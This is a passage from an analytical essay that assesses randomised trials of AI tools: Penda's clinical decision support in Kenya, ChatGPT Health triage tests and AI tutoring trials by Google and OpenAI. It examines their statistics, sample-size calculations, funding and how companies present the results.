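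| Both clinics | 120 of 4,000 (3.0%) | 150 of 4,000 (3.75%) |

The tool helps in each clinic but appears harmful in the combined results. An adjusted analysis removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic.

The real trial had a very uneven mix of clinics in its two groups. The Pipeline clinic supplied 585 patients to the group without the tool and only 90 to the group with it, while Kawangware supplied 24 and 329. The first study avoided this by dividing the clinicians within each clinic between the two groups. Agweyu and colleagues assigned clinicians in blocks of four, six or eight, and do not mention balancing the groups by clinic.

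The adjusted figure was the trial's primary analysis and is probably the better estimate, but it also depends on the choice of statistical model. The trial used a mixed-effects model, which allows each clinic and each clinician a separate underlying failure rate. Such models can give biased answers if results depend on how many patients each clinician sees, according to *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* reports odds ratios from 1.38 to 1.83 for a different trial, partly depending on whether the analysis averages over participants or over the groups they belong to. Without the number of failures in each Penda clinic, readers cannot tell how much of the change from 1.08 to 0.77 comes from the mix of clinics. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release anonymised data, which would let others check.

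The uncertainty is also large. The 95% interval around 0.77, roughly the values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool might have cut the odds of failure by 45% or raised them by 8%.

Michigan Public reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", adding that it was not statistically significant. That wording is misleading because there were eight more failures with the tool than without it. The 23% is a statistical model's estimate of what would have happened had the groups been comparable. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, gives the raw failure rates of 2.2% and 2.0% but not the adjusted estimate, so a reader might think the tool had done slight harm. The adjusted result is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to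 1 more.

### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and, consistent with the first study, found that clinicians with the tool did clearly better. Their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher.

Prescribing hardly changed. Among patients with a fever, 79% received antibiotics without the tool and 76% with it. The trial also found no clear difference in the treatment of high blood pressure, in wrong prescriptions of malaria drugs or in the diagnosis of malnourished children. Some of these groups were small (only 59 patients received a malaria drug), so the trial could have missed a moderate improvement. Still, if the tool had improved treatment as much as it improved the written plans, the prescriptions would probably show some sign of it.

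A clinician's notes are a surrogate outcome, and the first study gives a reason to doubt how closely they track health. Its physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, but only 4.3% of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better after eight days. Most of those errors evidently did not leave patients feeling ill by then.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether better notes reflect better decisions. They worked at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with community health workers, who have less training than doctors. Each worker examined a patient and wrote a care plan, then received feedback from a language model and could revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic independently examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment. The doctor later judged both of the worker's plans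 without knowing which was revised.

The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia didn't show a clear gain either. With the model's help, the workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions, and they did not detect significantly more disease.

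The academic physicians could judge only whether a plan fitted the rest of the notes. If a health worker had missed a symptom, it would be missing from the notes that both the physicians and the model read. The model's suggestions could therefore make the record more consistent without making it more accurate. The health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

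The Kenyan reviewers also worked from written records, so their ratings could contain the same error. The Nigerian study does not prove that they do, because clinical officers have different training, the tools differed, and the study did not measure patients' recovery.

Patient-reported outcomes have problems too. Korom and colleagues found that 12.3% of patients who had received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who had received inappropriate ones. Perhaps people who wanted an antibiotic and didn't get one looked for it elsewhere. Counting such visits as failures would penalise good prescribing. A 14-day limit also misses slow benefits. If Njeri had sent the baby home with a diagnosis of a cold, and the cold had cleared up, the visit might well have counted as a success.

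### Safety and cost

The panel in the second trial reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about a fifth of these cases and partly in another 57%. Across the trial, 27 patients went to hospital and 6 died. Independent reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

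Penda's staff checked 100 outputs of the 2024 version and judged none unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu et al., 2026) reports that trained physicians reviewed 1,469 records of the same version and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, a typical sample of 100 would contain about eight, so the two groups probably judged harm by different standards.

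In the second trial, OpenAI's charges for running the model came to four cents a patient. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents a patient lower with the tool, perhaps because clinicians chose cheaper drugs. That saving would more than cover the charges, but Agweyu and colleagues added this analysis after the trial, and the four cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software and training staff. The tool may also take up clinicians' time. In the first study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In the second, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

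### Who paid, and what OpenAI did

OpenAI funded the first study and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked there, and the company selected the physicians who rated the visits. Random assignment and blinded ratings limited how much OpenAI's commercial interest could influence the result. The company also reported no clear difference in patients' recovery, in both the paper and its announcement.

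The second trial was more independent of OpenAI than the first study, but some of the people running it still had a stake in the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues state that OpenAI had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication, and that Penda had chosen OpenAI's model before the company offered help. Two of the researchers, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, also led the first study and hold stock options in Penda. The senior author, Bilal Mateen, is chief AI officer at PATH and is working to introduce the tool in other countries.

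Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. The evidence on patients exists because Penda, PATH and a foundation chose to collect it.

### How many patients a clear answer would take

Suppose that the tool really does cut treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, which is about the size of the adjusted estimate. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

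n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices: a 5% risk of a false alarm if the tool does nothing, and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The calculation is

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.000025 ≈ 10,800,

or 21,600 patients in the two groups together.

That assumes every patient is a fully separate piece of evidence. Patients who see the same clinician are all affected by that clinician's habits, so a hundred patients of one clinician provide less information than a hundred patients of different clinicians. To allow for this clustering, the trial's planners multiplied the number of patients by 1.5, a factor called the design effect. The total becomes 32,400, more than three times the size of the actual trial.

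| Improvement to detect | Total patients before clustering | Total with a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.0% | 4,600 | 6,900 |
| Treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% | 21,600 | 32,400 |
| Treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.75% | 92,400 | 138,600 |
| Hospital admission or death from 0.4% to 0.3% | 109,500 | 164,200 |

The planners had aimed to detect the first of these improvements, and enrolled extra patients in case some dropped out. Agweyu and colleagues write that failures were rarer than they had expected, but the control group's rate of 2.0% was exactly what they had planned for. Their mistake was to hope that the tool would halve the failure rate. If the tool actually cut the rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial of this size had only about one chance in three of detecting the improvement.

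Mateen told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The article doesn't explain the figure, but the table shows two ways to get a similar number. One is to look for a smaller effect. If failures fell by about 13%, as treatment errors did in the first study, the rate would go from 2.0% to roughly 1.75%, and the trial would need almost exactly 139,000 patients. The other is to study rarer events. During the trial, PATH hired two academics to calculate how many patients it would take to measure a reduction in serious events such as hospital admissions and deaths. They concluded that a modest reduction would require more than 100,000, and PATH and its partners decided not to extend the trial. Neither calculation shows that checking the trial's own estimate of 5 fewer failures per 1,000 would take 139,000 patients.

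Penda could not settle the matter just by enrolling more patients, however, because the design effect grows with the number of patients per clinician. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is that number and ρ measures how alike one clinician's patients are. The planners expected about 90 patients per clinician, so their design effect of 1.5 implies a ρ of 0.5/89, or about 0.0056. At that value, 103 clinicians could never provide as much information as 18,400 independent patients, no matter how many people they saw, and the calculation requires 21,600 independent patients. At 90 patients each, a trial would need about 360 clinicians, far more than Penda employs.

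### No proven benefit, or too small a trial

A health ministry deciding whether to buy the tool could reasonably say nobody has shown that it helps patients. A randomised trial with nearly 10,000 patients and very good follow-up found no significant difference, and made a large benefit unlikely. It is possible to improve primary care outcomes by enough for a trial to detect. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial by Okeke (2023), in which adding one doctor to a public clinic in Nigeria improved patients' outcomes. A doctor costs far more than four cents a patient, but a ministry that wants healthier patients has other options with better evidence.

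Supporters of the tool can reply that the trial was likely to miss a worthwhile benefit. Penda already had regular audits and an older system of automatic reminders, so its clinicians had less room to improve than those in many public clinics. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, though OpenAI had named Penda's efforts to encourage its use as one of three reasons the first study succeeded.

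The control group may also have benefited from the tool. Penda has just over 100 clinical officers, so some in the control group had probably used AI Consult during the first study, which ended just days earlier. In that study, clinicians with the tool learned to avoid mistakes before it flagged them, so the share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%. If they kept those habits, the trial would understate the tool's benefit to clinicians who have never had it.

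A small effect could still be worth paying for. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year. If the tool prevents 5 failures per 1,000 visits, it prevents 2,000 a year for $16,000 in model charges, or $8 each. At the unfavourable end of the range, it would cause 400 extra failures a year for the same charges. Since most of the range is favourable and the reviewers found no sign of serious harm, Penda has a reasonable case for keeping a tool it has already built. The case is weaker for a ministry that would have to install record systems and train staff first.

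In July 2025, before the trial's results were out, Korom said that the first study had changed what Penda expected as its standard of care, and that Penda probably wouldn't want its clinicians to be completely without the tool (Park, 2025, *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics*). If other clinic networks adopt the tool on the same evidence, researchers will run out of clinicians without it to use as a comparison group. A network that plans to introduce the tool anyway could do so in stages and choose at random which clinicians get it first. If enough networks did this, they would supply the several hundred clinicians that a larger trial needs.

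## ChatGPT Health: wide use and an unknown net effect

ChatGPT Health advises patients directly, whereas AI Consult advises a clinician, who can examine the patient before acting on an alert. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for a small group of users on 7 January 2026 and began opening it to adults across the United States in July. Users can connect their medical records and fitness apps, then ask for help with a test result, a diet or an upcoming appointment. OpenAI described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" in its launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026).

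OpenAI's evidence that ChatGPT Health would do good consisted of usage figures, users' stories and HealthBench, a benchmark that also appears in Anthropic's system card. Outside researchers soon added evidence of failures. We cannot tell from all this evidence whether the chatbot has made people healthier.

### Forty million people a day

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), published in the month of the launch, reported that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, and that one in four of its 800 million regular users do so each week. By July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the weekly number at over 300 million. These figures cover ChatGPT as a whole. Even among people with access to the separate Health space, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it.

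Usage is good evidence of demand. People who could use a search engine for free keep coming back to ChatGPT, so they presumably find its answers useful. But patients often can't tell whether medical advice was good. Usage figures include people whose colds cleared up after a chat but would probably have cleared up anyway, as well as people who were wrongly reassured and may return with the next symptom.

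OpenAI also reports that seven in ten health conversations in the US happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. That is nine hours of the day's 24, so about 63% of conversations would fall outside clinic hours if people asked at a steady rate around the clock. Many people do ask when their doctor's office is closed, but we don't know how many of them would otherwise have phoned a nurse, searched the web or waited until morning.

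One of OpenAI's stories does suggest an answer to that question. Ayrin Santoso's mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost vision, and the family blamed fatigue. ChatGPT warned Santoso of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother went to hospital and has since recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye. Without the warning, she might well have stayed at home. But OpenAI chose which stories to publish, so they don't show how the typical user fares, and neither do the successes in Anthropic's launch announcement.

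### How HealthBench is built and scored

The launch announcement cited HealthBench as OpenAI's way of checking the model against clinical standards, but gave no score. HealthBench has 5,000 invented conversations about health, developed by OpenAI with 262 physicians. They cover 26 medical specialties and 49 languages, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The model being tested must write the best reply to the user's last message.

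Physicians wrote a marking scheme for each conversation, with about 48,000 criteria in all, or roughly ten per conversation. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains. Suppose a reply to a question about chest pain can earn 10 points for advising an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for avoiding jargon. A reply that advises an ambulance and avoids jargon, but doesn't ask about other symptoms, earns 14 of 20 points, or 70%.

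OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading with doctors' and found that the model agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. This is a modest standard, because doctors can disagree a good deal, as the Kenyan reviewers did, but it is probably the best available for open-ended answers.

Models now outscore doctors on such tests. Becker's Physician Leadership reports in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that OpenAI's tool for clinicians scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, a harder version, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. It also deliberately over-represented the hardest conversations, though that probably lowered the models' scores more than the doctors'.

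In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported a comparison that did not depend on a marking scheme. A panel of physicians rated answers from the free model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above answers by other physicians. OpenAI also monitors real conversations, and found that the share of health answers with a suspected factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. That figure alone does not show how common such problems are, because it would fit a fall from 10% of answers to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.029%.

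All of these evaluations measure capability, but a patient may misread an excellent answer, ignore it, or never get it because they left out an important symptom.

### The Mount Sinai test

The first independent test came within weeks. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. A team at the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February.

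The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results or vital signs. They put each of the 60 cases to ChatGPT Health 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. This produced 960 responses. Each time, the chatbot had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, and going to the emergency department. Three physicians had set the right answers using published guidelines.

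ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies. It also recommended seeing a doctor to 65% of patients who could have stayed at home. That rate was 95% when these patients gave only their symptoms and 34% when they included test results or vital signs. This somewhat supports letting users connect their records, although the extra data did not help with emergencies.

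The 52% comes from far fewer cases than 960 responses might suggest. The journal's *Peer Review File* contains the breakdown, along with an extra test that the researchers ran after a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies:

| Emergency | Responses | Told to see a doctor within 24–48 hours or later |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) | 32 | 5 (16%) |
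| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (extra test) | 128 | 0 |

The headline figure is the 33 failures in the first two rows divided by 64. Including the extra test makes the rate 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misjudges real emergencies, because the researchers chose the mix of illnesses. A reviewer also pointed out that changing details such as race and gender had little effect on the answers, so repeating a case 16 times added little information. The same problem arises at Penda when many patients see a single clinician.

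The asthma failure is still worrying. The chatbot detected rising carbon dioxide in the patient's blood, a warning sign, but then reasoned that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". Ramaswamy's team also tested 14 cases of people with suicidal thoughts. A crisis-line banner appeared in only four of them, and no more reliably in the more serious cases.

### Do invented cases resemble real questions?

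Pulse Today reported that OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and said it updates the model continuously. One of the journal's reviewers had similarly said that real users write long, disorganised messages and, in a true emergency, are more likely to call an ambulance than to open a chatbot.

Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their tidy descriptions made the task easier, so the chatbot would probably do no better with real patients. This is plausible but not certain, because a chatbot can ask real patients about details they leave out. In the test, the chatbot was instructed to pick an answer even if it would normally have asked for more information.

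*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests of other models, run in Australia, where ChatGPT Health was not available. The effect of answer format differed between cases. In the researchers' own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter from A to D, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words, which seemed to support the critics. In the four original emergency cases, tested on six models, the effect was reversed, with 17% under-triage in the original format and 50% in free text.

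All of those free-text failures were advice to see a doctor the same day, which counted as the 24–48 hour category. Many of the free-text answers also included advice to seek more urgent care if certain signs appeared, which a one-letter score can't capture. So the failure rate depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers. This weakens the 52% as a measure of danger, but it does not show that the chatbot is safe, because same-day care may be too slow for someone who is struggling to breathe.

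OpenAI's objection also applies to HealthBench, because its conversations are invented too. If invented cases are too unlike real ones to show where a model fails, they can't show that it performs well either.

### Members of the public did no better with a chatbot

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues had already run a randomised trial with human participants, also published in *Nature Medicine* in February. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the trial. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and used ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to do whatever they would normally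 do at home.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The results come from the journal publisher's press release, *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, on the news site Scimex. People with a chatbot did not beat the control group on either measure. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, most of the control group used a search engine, and they named the condition more than 40% of the time, significantly more often than the chatbot users. The models had the knowledge, but people using them were slightly worse at naming the condition, with an uplift ratio (U, as proposed by Vaccaro and colleagues) below 34.5/40, or about 0.86.

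Much of the trouble came from the conversations, in which participants gave the models incomplete information and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones. Two participants described symptoms of the same condition, bleeding around the brain, to GPT-4o. One said that "the worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised seeking help immediately. The other reported a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room.

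OpenAI responded that the models were out of date and that it had since addressed some of the concerns, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). That is fair, since the models were from 2024. In June the company said that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at asking users for missing context, the skill the Oxford participants most needed from their chatbots. But its evidence was physicians' ratings of answers, and the models in the Oxford trial also looked excellent until people used them. Another trial with people would be needed to find out how much has changed.

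The trial's participants were acting out a scenario and were not ill, so it measured whether they chose the right next step, which is a surrogate outcome for getting better. Testing newer models would not remove this limit.

### What would people have done without it?

Suppose that 1,000 people with a real emergency consult a chatbot, it tells 480 of them to go to hospital, and everyone follows the advice. That is the success rate behind the Mount Sinai headline. Whether the chatbot helped depends on what these people would have done otherwise:

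| Invented alternative | Would have gone to hospital | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 300 | 180 more go |
| Search engine | 450 | 30 more go |
| Phone line staffed by nurses | 700 | 220 fewer go |

A tool that fails half the time can still save lives if its users would otherwise have waited, but it can lead to deaths if they would otherwise have phoned a nurse. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not measure these alternatives, since no patients took part in their study, and usage figures don't show them either. The Oxford trial comes closest to measuring them because its control group could search the web, but a person with chest pain at 3am may have different options.

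The net effect also depends on everything else people ask about. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American family doctors' association, lists several low-stakes uses in which chatbots can help, such as explaining medical jargon and preparing questions for a doctor. A triage test covers none of these. But triage is a common use too. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for triage advice, cites a survey by the health research organisation KFF in which 41% of people who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. To estimate the net effect, one would need to know how often each kind of question comes up, how the chatbot changes what people do, and how much each change matters to their health, since one missed emergency may outweigh thousands of well-explained blood tests.

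### Two later trials

Nobody appears to have published a study tracking how ChatGPT Health's users fare, but two randomised trials in 2026 studied patients who used other chatbots before seeing a doctor.

Google ran one of these trials in its own health app. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot given detailed instructions for preparing patients with the same model given minimal instructions. In the first group, 74% of users felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57% in the second. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial can show only that one set of instructions worked better than the other. Patients' ratings also didn't correlate significantly with those of the clinicians who reviewed the conversations, another reason not to treat user satisfaction as a measure of medical quality.

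The other trial included the missing comparison. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) randomised 12,498 online appointments at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. For half of them, the patient got a link to a medical chatbot before the visit. Only 17% of these links led to a conversation.

The offer still changed treatment. The share of visits that ended in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%. These intention-to-treat effects include patients who were offered the chatbot but didn't use it. The effects for patients who used it (treatment-on-the-treated effects) were about six times as large, with the prescription share falling by 27 points and the test share rising by 16. Total spending did not change significantly.

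The chatbot's advice leaned the same way. It attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but gave no caution 94.5% of the time when it recommended tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers fear lawsuits over drug recommendations, while patients and hospitals bear the cost of unnecessary tests. Six widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed the same pattern when the researchers gave them the patients' opening messages.

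Chen and colleagues decline to say whether the net effect on patients was good or bad. Overprescribing is common in China, so fewer antibiotics may well be an improvement, but some patients may have missed drugs they needed. Slightly fewer patients came back to the hospital within two weeks, which could mean they had recovered or merely that they felt less need to return. In surveys that only 13% of patients answered, those with access to the chatbot were less satisfied and less inclined to follow their doctor's advice. Because all the patients had already booked an appointment, the trial also can't show whether a chatbot leads the right people to see a doctor in the first place.

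OpenAI could have run a useful trial at launch by admitting people from the ChatGPT Health waitlist by lottery. With their consent, it could have compared the hospital visits and health of those admitted and those still waiting a few months later. Since people on the waitlist could still use ordinary ChatGPT, this would have measured only what the new product added. To compare a chatbot with a search engine, a phone line or no advice, researchers would have to recruit people who don't already use a chatbot and offer one to a random half. Many would ignore the offer, so the trial would have to be much larger. At the Sichuan hospital's take-up of 17%, it would need about 34 times as many people as a trial in which everybody used the tool, because the required number grows with the inverse square of take-up (1/0.171² ≈ 34). Few academic teams could afford that, but OpenAI could recruit volunteers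 from its hundreds of millions of users, along with their relatives.

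## Trials of AI tutoring by Google and OpenAI

Google and OpenAI have each run randomised trials of whether their chatbots help people learn, and Anthropic has run one with people learning to code. Learning is easier to study this way than health because every pupil's test score adds information about whether the tool works. At Penda, by contrast, treatment failed for about 2% of patients, so most patients' outcomes provided little information about the tool's effect.

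In a trial in Sierra Leone, Google found that pupils learned more maths in lessons that used its chatbot, but Google gives customers a more flattering figure than the trial's main result. OpenAI's first trial had mixed results, and the company is now building its own system for measuring learning.

### Maths lessons in Sierra Leone

Guided Learning is a setting in Google's Gemini chatbot that takes pupils through a problem with questions and rarely gives the answer outright. Google launched it in August 2025 and began testing it in schools that October. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) describes the trial, which involved 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools in Port Loko District. Within each school and grade, the researchers chose half of the classes at random to use Gemini. The others had their usual maths lessons.

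The Gemini classes were asked to use the chatbot in two of their four weekly maths periods, which came to 90 minutes a week, or 12 hours over eight weeks. The teacher introduced a topic, the pupils worked on it in pairs at a shared tablet or computer, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Every teacher had the same one-day training before finding out which classes would get Gemini. Many taught both Gemini and non-Gemini classes, so differences in teacher quality are unlikely to explain the result.

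Google published its plan in advance and hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, which wrote the tests, gave them before and after the trial, and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Half of the questions covered topics taught during the trial, and the rest covered broader maths. Google therefore had less influence over the scores than OpenAI had in the first Penda study, where it chose the physicians who rated the visits.

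The trial compared a package of devices, pair work, a set lesson structure and Gemini against ordinary lessons. It cannot show how much of any gain came from the AI, because the comparison classes had no devices. Google acknowledges that the intervention was "not a technological fix". EducAid, a charity, stationed monitors at each school to charge the tablets and fix faults, and a ministry copying the intervention might also need similar staff.

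### The overall gain

Pupils in the Gemini classes finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead. The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and researchers use it to compare results from different tests. A gain of this size would move a middle-ranked pupil to about the 60th percentile. The figure is the intention-to-treat effect, so it includes pupils who used Gemini less than planned.

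The 95% interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, so the true gain could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The interval is wide because Google randomised 48 classes rather than 1,763 individual pupils, and classmates share a teacher, just as many of Penda's patients shared a clinician.

The result also depends on an adjustment for pupils' earlier scores. Without it, the gain was 0.216 SD, which could easily have been chance. The Gemini classes happened to start 0.167 SD behind. A pupil who started 1 SD ahead typically finished about 0.27 SD ahead, so the weaker start would have lowered the Gemini classes' final scores by roughly 0.27 × 0.167 = 0.045 SD. Adding that back gives 0.261, close to the published 0.258. Researchers routinely make this adjustment, and the adjusted figure is the better estimate, but one trial with a lower limit of 0.027 is not strong evidence of a large effect.

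Google also expresses the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning, based on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This conversion implies that pupils there normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD in a year. For a study in Arizona, Accelerate, an American non-profit research organisation, equated 0.11 SD with about three extra months of learning (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). At that rate, Google's 0.258 SD would be about seven months. The SDs are a better guide than the years or months, which depend heavily on the benchmark.

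Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. The estimated effect was 0.250 SD for a pupil with a baseline score of zero, which was about average, and rose by 0.195 SD with each additional SD of baseline score. A pupil who started 1 SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, and one who started 1 SD below gained about 0.06 SD. Google says it wants weaker pupils to gain the most, and that better AI alone won't achieve this.

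The two grades also had very different results. In grade 8, the Gemini classes gained about 0.35 SD, while in grade 7 they finished 0.08 SD behind the others. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so that estimate may be unreliable. Google reports the grade 7 estimate in an appendix. Its announcement, Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026), discusses the gap between stronger and weaker pupils but not the gap between grades.

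Outsiders cannot easily investigate these differences. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists register experiments, the data are not public or available on request, and dropping out was unrelated to whether a class had Gemini. Yet *Teaching with Gemini* reports that 93.3% of pupils in the Gemini classes stayed to the end, compared with 90.7% in the others, and that the difference was statistically significant. The difference is probably too small to explain the gain, but other researchers could check such details if they had the data.

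### Two figures for 12 hours of use

Google also estimated how much pupils gained from using Guided Learning for the 12 hours it had asked for. It reported a gain of 0.380 SD for reaching 12 hours. It also reported a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, which comes to about 0.19 SD over 12 hours, half the first figure, although both estimates come from the same trial.

Google randomised which classes got Gemini, but not how long each pupil used it. Both figures are treatment-on-the-treated effects. For the larger one, Google in effect divided the overall gain of 0.258 by the share of pupils who reached 12 hours (69%), which gives about 0.37, close to the 0.380 from its full statistical model. For the smaller one, it divided the same gain by the average hours of use in Gemini classes (about 15), which gives about 0.017.

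The larger figure, 0.38 SD, is right only if Gemini did nothing for pupils who used it for less than 12 hours, even those who stopped at 11. The same kind of division was reasonable in the earlier example of doctors who were offered a model, because they either used it or ignored it completely. But many of the pupils who missed Google's target had probably used Gemini for hours.

A hypothetical example shows how the method exaggerates. Suppose that each hour adds 0.016 SD, and that 69% of pupils do 18 hours while the other 31% do 10. The first group gains 0.29 SD and the second 0.16, for an average of about 0.25. Dividing that average by 0.69 gives 0.36, which is more than either group gained, because the calculation counts the second group's progress as the first group's. It also treats the gain from 18 hours as the effect of reaching 12 hours.

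The per-hour figure also depends on the assumption that each hour adds the same amount. If the early hours help most, 12 hours could add more than 0.19 SD. But it seems unlikely that all the benefit appears at the twelfth hour.

| What the figure describes | Gain | A pupil at the 50th percentile moves to | Google's conversion to years of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in a class that was given Gemini | 0.258 SD | 60th | 1.2–1.7 |
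| 12 hours, if fewer hours achieve nothing | 0.380 SD | 64th | 1.8–2.5 |
| 12 hours, if every hour adds the same | 0.19 SD | 57th | 0.9–1.3 |

On its product page for LearnLM, its work on models for education, Google uses the second row. It tells customers that at least 12 hours of Guided Learning moved pupils from the 50th to the 64th percentile, or 1.8 to 2.5 years ahead, and leaves out the overall effect. Ghahramani gives both results, but says pupils "saw" the larger gain in classes that met the target, although that gain comes from the division and nobody observed it directly.

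*Teaching with Gemini* also states that pupils benefited more the more they used Guided Learning. The per-hour figure does not show this, because it is the overall gain divided by the hours of use and would be the same even if the pupils with the most hours had learned the least.

Google was surprised that 69% of pupils reached the target, because only about 5% of people typically use voluntary educational software as intended. But teachers had put Gemini on the timetable, so most pupils only had to come to class. Use would probably be lower at a school that bought Guided Learning for homework.

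The product page also cites an earlier trial with a more demanding comparison, in which Google and the tutoring company Eedi tested LearnLM with 165 pupils in the UK. Human tutors checked the model's messages. Pupils who got help from LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve new problems on the next topic than those who had human tutors alone. The trial tested the model under supervision, which costs more than a chatbot on its own.

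### OpenAI's study-mode trial

ChatGPT has a similar setting called study mode, which guides students through a topic and checks that they understand it. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. One group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. The other two groups used different versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes.

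In microeconomics, students who were offered study mode scored about 15% higher than the first group. In neuroscience, OpenAI found no clear difference, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

The 15% is a relative figure, so it could mean a rise from 40 marks to 46 or from 60 to 69. Comparing it with Google's 0.258 SD would require knowing the spread of the scores. OpenAI was still analysing the data when it published these results. With two exams, there was about a one-in-ten chance (1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10) of at least one statistically significant difference even if study mode had no effect. Still, OpenAI chose a realistic comparison, since students without a chatbot do use search engines, and it reported the disappointing exam result as well as the encouraging one.

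### The Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite

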